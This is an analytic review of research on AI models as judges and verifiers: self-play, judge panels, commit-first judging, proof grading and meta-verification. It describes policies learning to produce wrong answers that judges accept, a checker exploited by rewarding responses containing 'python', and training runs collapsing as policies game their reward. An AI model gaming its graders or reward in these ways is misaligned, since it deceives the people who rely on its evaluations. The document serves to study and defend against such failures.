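A test by Jin and colleagues suggests that most of a judge's errors can be independent of the response. Models solved medical image questions a second time with the wrong answer hidden. They mostly made the same error again, and only 8.3% of their new answers were correct. Most false acceptances on these questions would probably have occurred even if the response had not influenced the judge.

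### A model that trains on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, describes a very different case, in which the judge could solve nearly every problem but still accepted most of the wrong answers. (This is Chenyu Zhou. Yefan Zhou led the study with 15 models.)

The experiments use self-play, in which one model is both the policy and the judge. Qwen3-4B answered each of 128 grade-school problems from GSM8K four times and scored its own answers. It then trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, which made it more likely to write answers like the accepted ones. A standard run had two such rounds. A program checked the final answers against an answer key that the model was never given.

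On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. The share of correct answers changed little, from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou deliberately suppressed the policy's reasoning. Thinking was off, and the policy had to give its final answer before a "trace" of its reasoning, so it probably chose a number before working it out.

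We can calculate the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy from the judge's error rates. Let EM (for "exact match") be the true accuracy, FPR the false positive rate, and FNR the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Since the true positive rate is 1 − FNR, the earlier formula for the share of answers that a judge marks correct becomes

pass rate = EM × (1 − FNR) + (1 − EM) × FPR.

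Subtracting EM from both sides gives

gap = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × FNR.

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of correct ones. The gap between the share of answers it accepted and the share that were correct was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.507, which matches the difference between 71.6% accepted and 20.9% correct.

The gap cannot exceed 1 − EM, the share of answers that are wrong, because FPR is at most 1 and FNR is at least 0. This ceiling is true by arithmetic, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments can show how close the gap comes to it.

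| Qwen3 policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap (points) | Gap after self-play (points) | False positive rate after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, grade-school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| 8B, grade-school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| 4B, grade-school mathematics, chain of thought | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
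| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | Not reported |

When the policy could reason, the gap was small mainly because the policy gave few wrong answers. The judge still accepted more than half of them.

### Did the answers change, or only the judge?

The same model was learning as both policy and judge, so it could have become a more lenient judge. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade answers from before and after self-play on a subset of 128 problems. Its false positive rate rose from 65% on the earlier answers to 89% on the later ones. Because this judge had not changed, its decision criterion could not have fallen, so the policy's wrong answers must have become easier for it to accept.

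The wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly structured, shorter on average than before, and contained arithmetic errors. In a control run, Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap did not grow, so the judge's reward caused the problem.

Other judges were also more likely to accept the trained policy's wrong answers. The figures in this table come from one of the three runs, and each cell shows the values before and after self-play.

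| Judge | False positive rate | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 36.0 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31.1 → 8.6 |

Llama's false positive rate rose least, but Llama also rejected more correct answers. Its true positive rate, calculated by adding its two figures, fell from 75% to 65%.

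### Why a panel gives little protection

The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after self-play, and 65% on average over three runs. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918).

Zhou explains the difference with a model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Suppose that half of all wrong answers look plausible, and that each of two judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false positive rate of 50%, so if their mistakes were independent, both would accept 25% of wrong answers. But both accept 81% of the plausible ones and 1% of the rest, which is 41% of all wrong answers.

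The argument applies to any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, including majority and unanimous votes. If training makes wrong answers so plausible that each judge alone is almost certain to accept them, a panel using any such rule will accept them too.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the panel's false positive rate from 41% to 73%, and that of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%. True accuracy did not change.

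However, the argument applies only if all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. Judges with different weaknesses could correct one another, and the panel in the table accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than its strictest member. The argument also does not apply to a judge that solves the problem itself, because that judge's verdict need not depend on how plausible the response looks.

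### A limit for judges that answer first

If the judge works out its own answer independently of the response and accepts the response only when the answers match, it can accept a wrong response only by making the same mistake. A judge that works out $100 for the coat will accept $100 but reject $90.

The probability of making the same mistake cannot be higher than the probability of making any mistake. Therefore

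FPR ≤ 1 − solving accuracy,

where the solving accuracy is the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the response got wrong. This is the independence bound. How far the false positive rate falls below it depends on how often the judge's mistakes match the policy's.

When its reasoning was no longer suppressed, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so the ceiling is 0.07. Strictly, the ceiling should be calculated from its accuracy on only the problems that the policy got wrong, and the 93% seems to cover all the problems. But about 70% of the answers in the 128-problem subset were wrong, so even if all the judge's mistakes fell on those problems, the ceiling would be only about 0.10.

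Zhou then tested three ways of judging the answers that the policy wrote after self-play.

| Procedure for Qwen3-4B | Test problems | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the answer, reject if uncertain, and return a score | 128 | 0.719 |
| Write "My answer: ..." with the response in view, then accept only a match | 128 | 0.012 |
| Solve without seeing the response, then accept only a match | 1,319 | 0.010 |

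The recompute instruction left the false positive rate at roughly ten times the ceiling. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted about one wrong answer in the whole subset, even though the response was still in its prompt. When it solved the problems without seeing the responses, it accepted 97% of the correct responses, so it had not simply become stricter.

Llama-3.1-8B improved similarly. Committing to an answer first lowered its false positive rate to 0.035 and raised its discrimination from 8 to 91 points. These judges could solve the problems, so shared misconceptions explain very few of the wrong answers they had accepted.

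### Had the judge's own answer been influenced?

Zhou attributes the false acceptances to anchoring. The term comes from psychology, where Tversky and Kahneman described how people's numerical estimates move toward a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies a related effect in judges that see scores from an earlier evaluation.

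Another possible explanation, besides anchoring, is that the judge in the scoring condition never worked out an answer. It was already instructed to solve the problem independently, but it had only 256 tokens to return two scores and an explanation, with the explanation listed last. A judge that followed this order would give its scores before writing any reasoning. The recompute instruction apparently did not change this format.

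Committing first therefore changed more than the order of the steps, because the judge also had to write down an answer and make a comparison instead of giving a score. It may also have had more room to reason. In a later experiment with Gemma, the judge that scored responses had 256 tokens, while the one that solved the problems blind had 2,048 tokens and thinking turned on. Zhou's claim that the scoring and commit-first judges differed only in whether they committed first is too strong.

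The commit-first result is some evidence against anchoring in the strict sense. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time with the response in view, so wrong answers in its prompt rarely influenced its solution. The scoring judge probably failed because its verdict did not depend on a solution of its own. By contrast, GPT-4 often copied the mistakes it was grading in the early test by Zheng and colleagues.

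We also cannot tell how much the derivation influenced the judge. In Zhou's formal description, the judge scores a question and a final answer, but the appendix shows that it also saw the trace. No experiment removed the trace, so the judge might have accepted the answers just as readily without it. The traces were also short and probably written after the answer, so they were a milder test than a long and careful wrong derivation would be.

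The result is encouraging for reasoning judges, but it covers a narrow case. A judge that can solve the problem is hard to mislead if it has room to write out a solution and its verdict depends on the answer it reaches.

### Measuring the influence in bits

Zhou also estimates the mutual information between the response and the judge's answer, which is how much knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the two are independent.

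The calculation starts from the excess over the ceiling, Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649. If the judge's answer matches the wrong response this much more often than independence allows, then showing the response must change the probabilities of the judge's possible answers by at least Δ on average. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality converts a change of this size into a minimum amount of information:

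I ≥ 2Δ² = 2 × 0.649² ≈ 0.84 nats,

or about 1.2 bits, since a nat is about 1.44 bits.

This estimate assumes that the judge accepted a response only when it matched the judge's own answer. Zhou acknowledges the assumption, but it is probably false for a judge that scored the response before writing any solution. Such a judge could have a false positive rate of 0.719 just because it was lenient.

The proof also has a problem. It compares the judge's answer after seeing a particular response with its average answer over all the responses it might see, but the ceiling of 0.07 comes from a judge that saw no response. Suppose every response to the coat question says $100 and the judge always copies it, although the judge would answer $96 without seeing a response. The response then determines the judge's answer, yet the mutual information is zero because the response to that question never varies.

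The 0.84 figure is therefore not a reliable lower bound on mutual information. If the judge accepted only matches, the same calculation would give a valid lower bound on a different quantity, the average divergence between the answers the judge gives with and without seeing a response.

### An independent answer as the reward

Zhou also repeated the self-play runs with a reward based on the judge's blind solution. The policy was rewarded only when its answer matched the one the judge had reached without seeing the policy's response. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas with the ordinary reward its false positive rate had risen to 89% on the same problems.

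The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the independent reward prevented the inflated scores but did not make the policy better at mathematics.

A second set of runs used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. With Gemma's own scores as the reward, the false positive rate rose from 54% to 75–82% in three of five runs. It did not rise in the other two, so the policy does not always find answers that exploit the judge, at least in a run this short. When the policy was instead rewarded for matching Qwen3-4B's blind solution, none of three runs had inflated scores, and the false positive rate stayed near 0.5%.

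### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Zhou's main experiments are an unusually favorable test of having the judge solve each problem first. The policy made most of its mistakes because it could not reason, whereas the judge could. A policy that can reason makes its mistakes on harder problems, and a judge of similar ability may get those wrong too.

The results were more modest on programming problems, where the policy did reason. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and the judge's verdicts decided which one was selected. Zhou measured the gap between how often the judge accepted the selected program and how often that program passed hidden tests. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points. With Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, it increased the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

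The independence bound also helps explain why telling judges to solve the question first did so little in JUPE, the image benchmark by Cai and colleagues. On average, the 14 judges answered only 52.1% of the questions correctly. If their mistakes were spread evenly across the questions, a fully independent judge could still accept up to 48% of the wrong answers. The actual bound is probably higher, because the questions that GPT-5.4 mini got wrong are likely hard for the judges too.

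Solving first can still work when the ceiling is high, since two models can make different mistakes on the same question. But a high ceiling offers little protection, and JUPE's judges had almost no room to write a solution anyway.

The bound is more informative on JUPE's easy questions, of which the judges solved 93.2%. If the judges had solved each question independently and accepted only answers that matched their own, they would have accepted at most 6.8% of the invented wrong answers. They actually accepted about 23% when the answers came with a persuasive explanation, so shared misconceptions can explain less than a third of these acceptances.

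Solving the problem first has another drawback, which the bound does not reflect. A judge that accepts only responses that match its own answer will reject a correct response whenever it gets the problem wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe an extreme case with three possible answers and a judge that always chooses a wrong one. Such a judge would do worse than a coin toss, because it rejects every correct response and accepts half of the wrong ones, since there are only two wrong answers to choose from.

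The medical questions studied by Jin and colleagues come close to the worst case for the bound. Each model judged its own answers and corrected only 8.3% of its mistakes when it solved the questions again, so the bound was about 92%. When Jin and colleagues based the verdict on the new solution, the average false positive rate rose from about 73% to 90%. Hiding the response made the judge formally more independent, but its second attempt added little information to the first.

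Their alternative, MirageCheck, uses the second solution only to find a point of disagreement, which the model turns into a narrow question about the image. A fresh run answers that question without seeing either solution, and MirageCheck keeps the original answer only if the fresh run's answer supports it. In the coat example, the answers $100 and $96 differ because of the second price change, so the narrow question would be how many dollars a 20% rise adds to $80.

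MirageCheck lowered the average false positive rate to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method, which has the model describe the image before seeing the answer. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

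## Proofs and other cases where the argument itself is graded

Having a judge commit to its own answer first works well when it can solve the problem, but helps little with proofs. The question already states what to prove, so the judge has no short answer to compute and compare, and a valid proof may differ from the judge's own. The judge has to read the argument closely enough to find a gap without being persuaded to overlook it. A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem because a small program checks every step mechanically, but it works only on arguments that someone has translated into its formal language.

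The same difficulty arises when a response reaches the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose a response claims that the coat costs $96 because prices never quite recover from a sale. If a judge works out $96 itself, the match between the two answers doesn't show whether the response's reasoning is sound.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested judges on 1,001 solutions of this kind. They took correct solutions to grade-school and competition problems and introduced a flaw by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, removing a fact from the question that the solution relied on, or having another model write a circular argument for the same answer. Nine reasoning models, all set to high reasoning effort, graded each solution from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw.

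The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and to at most 2.6% of the solutions with wrong answers. Their grading was much less accurate when a flawed argument ended in the expected answer.

| Grader | Flawed solutions given full marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% |
| People | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.3% |
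| GPT-5 | 48.4% |
| o1 | 74.8% |

The human figure comes from 195 adults in the United States, who solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions, a gap of about 6 points. GPT-5 solved nearly all of the problems but correctly graded 51.6% of the flawed solutions.

Even so, Claude Fable 5 was a better judge than people were. People gave full marks to 83.1% of the sound solutions, so their discrimination was about 58 points, compared with at least 74 for Claude Fable 5. The human gap is small partly because people made more mistakes when solving. People also graded only grade-school problems, while the models' set included competition problems, which the models graded less accurately.

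Most models caught the circular arguments, but all of them did poorly on solutions with a missing step, where people were also close to chance. One problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The solution goes straight from the 40 miles left after the first stop to the answer that the stops are 25 miles apart, without mentioning the 15 miles. Some teachers would probably accept this. The grading instructions penalise "logical leaps", but none of their six worked examples has a missing step, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about how much working a solution must show.

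### How the judges excused the flaws

Sun and colleagues had another model classify the judges' chains of thought. Judges often solved the problem themselves, confirmed the answer matched, and then either missed the flaw or noticed something odd and explained it away. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap in the bike-trip solution but decided the student must have used the 15 miles "internally".

GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution to a problem about toy cars and trucks. The solution cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserted that there were 20 trucks. The judge called the principle unnecessary but harmless, and credited the student with an equation that the student never wrote.

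These judges had the right answer and treated it as evidence that the steps were valid, rather than following the derivation. Solving the problem first therefore does not prevent this error, and it may even give the judge a reason to accept flawed steps.

The chains of thought are only moderate evidence of this, because the classifying model agreed with human readers about 74% of the time and several developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning. So Sun and colleagues also took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to each final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of their verdicts, depending on the model.

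So the flawed solutions were clearly more likely to pass because their final answers were right. But a judge that rejects the altered version may not have found the original flaw, because the new answer is wrong and usually contradicts the solution's last step.

Another test bears on whether longer reasoning helps. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of the open model GPT-oss-20B to estimate whether the model was treating a solution as valid. On flawed solutions that the model went on to accept, the estimate began near 50% and rose above 80% as the model reasoned. Some rise is to be expected because the researchers selected these cases by the model's final verdict. Still, the model seems to have started undecided and reasoned its way to acceptance.

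Process reward models, which are trained specifically to score individual steps, had the same weakness. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers.

### Giving the judge a trusted answer

If a judge relies on the final answer to assess the argument, giving it a trusted answer should help mainly when the response's answer is wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested this on errors that models made naturally. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions. Physicists and AI reviewers looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled their disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the steps.

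Eight judges assessed whether each solution contained an error. Their balanced accuracy averaged 63.7% without the answer and 79.6% with an answer labelled as known to be correct. The gain came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share of errors detected rose by 29.9 percentage points.

For the 24 solutions with right answers, error detection fell 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the trusted answer may have made these errors harder to find or had no effect. Nothing suggests that it helped, even though the prompt warned that a correct answer can follow from a false step.

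A program that only compared final answers would do better on this set than the average judge. It would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions, because their answers are wrong, and miss the other 24, whose answers are right. It would flag none of the 130 sound solutions, for a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. A high score from a judge that has the answer key is therefore weak evidence that it can check an argument.

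Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions fixed and supplied false answers. When seven judges saw a solution's own wrong answer labelled as known to be correct, they flagged faulty solutions at a rate 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact false step when given no answer. Judges passed the solution in 98 of these cases when they had the false answer, and in 2 when they had the true one.

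Strong judges were no less vulnerable. The share of faulty solutions that Claude Fable 5 flagged fell from 83.3% without an answer to 19.2% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

The reverse manipulation, in which the supposedly correct answer conflicted with a sound solution, led judges to invent faults. It raised the share of sound solutions they flagged by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the argument rather than the final answer. A judge can therefore fault a particular step because it believes the answer is wrong.

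Trusting an answer described as certain can be reasonable, but reference answers are sometimes false. Of 99 physics questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective.

The study provides limited evidence about reasoning judges for two reasons. First, judges had to give their verdict before a one-sentence reason, so those without a separate thinking stage could not reason before deciding. Second, most of the errors in solutions with right answers were minor. Models had repaired or abandoned some, and others did not affect the result. Only 2 of the 24 solutions had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer.

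### Grading Olympiad proofs

Proofs have no separate final answer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, in reference proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error matched a deduction in a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests models on competition mathematics. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7.

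The study measures agreement using a weighted Cohen's kappa, in which larger disagreements count more. The experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Although most of the models ran in thinking mode, none reached 0.70 agreement with the experts' grades, even when given a reference proof and the marking scheme. Without these, the best model reached 0.53. The study covers 20 models across its experiments.

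The judges' mistakes often favoured the response. When given the reference proof and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average and Kimi-K2.5 about 2.2. The test may make this more likely, because a reference proof with one planted error looks very much like the original.

In the best grading method, MABGrader, the model writes a justification for every possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair these justifications are. An algorithm assigns more ratings to the grades that look most promising or that it has tested least. The table compares MABGrader with ProofGrader, an earlier prompt. With ProofGrader, each model graded every proof 16 times, and the most common grade counted.

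| Judge | Agreement with experts | Average grading error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 → 0.66 | −0.71 → −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 → 0.35 | +2.21 → +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 → 0.63 | +1.33 → +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 → 0.57 | +1.89 → −0.98 |

Ospanov and colleagues report a 26.4% improvement in agreement, which is the average of the relative gains for four judges. The strongest judge did not improve. The other three seem to benefit mainly by grading less generously, perhaps because they have to consider the case against the proof as well as the case for it. The method needs a reference proof and a marking scheme, so it cannot yet grade a proof of something new.

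Pass-or-fail grading with such materials is less demanding. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a reference proof and a grading rubric. Two of the three cheap open models agreed with human decisions about as well as leading proprietary models did. When all three cheap models had to accept a proof for it to pass, human graders had passed 85.5% of the accepted proofs and failed the rest, about one in seven.

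Judges can make serious grading errors when the question itself contains the false claim, as selected examples from *QEDBENCH* (2026) show. In one algebra problem, the statement to prove was false, and human graders gave 0 to responses that did not point this out. Nearly every leading AI judge gave 0.9 out of 1 to responses that invented algebraic facts to prove it. A judge could have caught the error by checking those facts. On other faulty problems, judges took marks off responses that pointed out the mistake.

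### Verifiers that share the prover's context

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a system that attempts proofs of open research problems and report how its early verifiers failed. When one model session both wrote and checked a proof, it tended to accept its own argument, errors included. In their earliest attempts, they had the same model write and check proofs in separate calls, so the verifier did not see the prover's working, but it still often missed subtle flaws. They attribute this to the prover and verifier sharing the same habits of reasoning.

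This is a case report without a controlled comparison. An and colleagues give no error rates for the early designs, and when they later removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they did not test this one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a model that wrote and assessed a proof in a single output, which tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

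QED's final verifier sees only the problem and the finished proof. It compares the proved statement with the original word by word and checks every citation before it examines the individual steps. In one set of runs, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. An and colleagues do not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound, so the verifier may have avoided accepting flawed proofs by being very strict.

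GPT-5.5 was both prover and verifier in those runs. A model can therefore check its own proofs without being lenient, at least when the verifier has a separate context and a detailed list of checks.

### Checking whether the reported errors exist

One way to stop a judge from drifting along with an argument is to make it search for errors. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. If experts gave the proof a score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

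R = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its output had the right format.

This formula rewards a verifier for a correct score even if it misidentifies the error. Suppose experts scored a proof 0 because its third step fails. A verifier that also gives 0, but blames an imaginary mistake in the first step, receives the full reward of 1, so it learns to score proofs correctly without learning to find their actual errors.

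Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of verifier reports and multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a verifier gets little or no reward for a correct score if its report invents a fault.

The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so part of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write reports that this model rates highly. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a firmer standard, in which a meta-verifier compares the reported errors with those experts marked in the same proof.

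Meta-verification also helped Shao and colleagues label new proofs. They generated many reports on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every report that claimed a fault. A proof received a low score only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports giving that score, and a full score only if it confirmed none of the reported faults. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

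### Separating the search for errors from the verdict

OSVerify also checks reported errors, but it uses the result to decide the verdict. Liu (2026), who helped develop the system, compares it in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* to a human referee who first suspects a step and then works out whether the problem is real and fatal.

A proposer splits the solution into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each, with the whole solution still in view. A validator then classifies each proposed error separately as not real, minor or substantial. It classifies each error 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" verdicts for any single error reaches a set threshold. In the coat example, the proposer might object that the 20% rise applies to $80 and not to $100, and the validator would then judge only that objection.

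The design assumes that an error is easier to confirm than to find. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the open model gpt-oss-120b on research-level proofs. The model's AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual proposed errors.

They then compared complete procedures, allowing each to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. The table shows the false positive rate of each under that limit. The baseline judges each whole solution 16 times and rejects it if enough of the verdicts are negative.

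| Procedure with gpt-oss-120b | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

OSVerify's gain does not come simply from applying a stricter criterion, because the comparison holds fixed the share of valid solutions rejected. Extra computation does not explain the gain either, because OSVerify beat voting at every token budget tested on FirstProof-Eval, the research-level set.

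The exact figures are less certain than they look. The sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows a procedure to reject at most two valid solutions in the first set and one in each of the others. The researchers also used the same solutions to choose the thresholds and to measure the results.

The trained validator's large gain on Putnam100 may have come partly from learning to recognise the style of official solutions. The valid solutions in Putnam100 are official ones, while models wrote the invalid ones, and the training data included other Putnam problems. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the valid and invalid solutions, training did not help. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the proposer, which had missed the errors that remained.

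The validator also works with other ways of finding errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one independently. When Nie and colleagues added their validator to this method on Hard2Verify, the share of invalid solutions rejected rose from 89.6% to 94.4% at the 5% limit. When the method was not allowed to reject any valid solutions, the share rose from 0 to 92.6%, evidently because false alarms had been the main obstacle.

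Other systems also give a specific objection more weight than general approval. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject a proof, however many reviews approve of it. This makes it harder for a persuasive argument to pass by convincing most reviewers, but it can also lead to valid proofs being rejected. The method in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) rejected every invalid proof in a set of 21, including some that made false mathematics look rigorous, but failed to verify 3 valid ones.

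OSVerify has also found errors in real research. Nie and colleagues ran it on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and it found a mistake in each that human experts then confirmed, although the main conclusions survived. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, that leading models had checked in 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify found one while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than some of the models that had missed it. The developers selected these cases, which do not show how often the system raises false alarms on research papers.

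## Models trained against reasoning judges

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of responses. In training, the policy keeps writing new ones, and each round of verdicts makes it more likely to write whatever the judge rewarded. A mistake the judge rarely makes on a benchmark can therefore become its most common one during training. This happened in the run by Zhao and colleagues that collapsed into reasoning openers, and in Zhou's self-play experiments. In Zhou's experiments, the policy learned to write wrong answers that its judge accepted, but few of them still passed once the judge had to commit to its own answer first.

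### How a rare error becomes common

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen during training. Suppose each new version of the policy learns to reproduce the responses that the judge accepted from the previous version, in the same proportions. At first, one response in 1,000 contains a trick that the judge always accepts, and the judge accepts half of the other responses. Each round then doubles the odds that a response contains the trick. About half of all responses contain it after 10 rounds, and 97% after 15. On a benchmark built from the original policy's responses, the trick would have affected only 0.1% of the verdicts, too few for anyone to notice.

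Random errors do much less harm than systematic ones. Most of the studies below train the policy with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the judge's errors are random, a correct response earns a higher reward on average than a wrong one, by a margin of TPR − FPR, the judge's discrimination. A policy trained against a judge with low discrimination should still learn in the right direction, only more slowly.

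Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, leaving a discrimination of just 20 points. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

In another experiment they review, researchers planted a single error in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker rewarded wrong responses containing the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training without the error. An error that worked only half the time did not cause this drop, because the trick didn't earn enough reward for the model to adopt it.

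Whether a policy finds a way to trick the judge also depends partly on luck. In one set of ten runs with the same judge, five collapsed, mostly into empty responses. A single training run without problems is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

Training against an imperfect judge can also make correct responses more common, so the judge's errors don't always leave the policy worse off. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when they do. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) They assume that the judge never changes and never rejects a correct response. If it accepts a share p of the policy's responses, and a share q of the accepted ones are wrong, the policy is correct with probability

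C = p(1 − q).

Training increases p, because p is the average reward. If ṗ, q̇ and Ċ are the rates at which p, q and C change, then

Ċ = (1 − q)ṗ − pq̇.

Correctness therefore falls while the reward rises whenever pq̇ exceeds (1 − q)ṗ. Suppose p grows from 60% to 80% while q grows from 10% to 40%. The reward rises by 20 points, but the share of correct responses falls from 54% to 48%, and accepted errors grow from 6% of all responses to 32%.

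Whether q grows depends on how the policy's correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses resemble one another. Moya and colleagues describe each group by the change to the model's parameters that would raise the group's log-probability fastest. Call these changes s_G for correct responses, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected responses. Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

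The first term is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. On the coat question, rejected responses might ramble, correct ones might be tidy, and convincing wrong ones might be tidier still. A policy that learns to write tidily would then produce more correct responses and more convincing wrong ones, but the wrong ones would increase faster. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors tend to reinforce themselves once they are common. The condition applies only to one moment in training, because all three directions change as the policy learns.

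### Small judges that imitate a larger one

Liu and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges as sources of reward for ordinary instructions that have no answer key, such as requests for essays. Instead, they used the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, which reasoned at length about each response before scoring it from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it using about 164,000 of these judgments.

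The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to give only the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's chains of thought as well as its scores. They then trained on their own reasoning. If the gold judge's score was s and theirs was ŝ, their reward was

1 − (ŝ − s)²/81.

The small judges then supplied the reward for three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 training steps. Liu and colleagues tracked how the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy on 1,000 new instructions. The gold judge's scores had no direct effect on the policies.

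Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score from their training judge. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell severely, whatever the size of the training judge, although larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. Liu and colleagues also tried penalising a policy for moving too far from its original behaviour, but none of the four penalty strengths prevented the fall.

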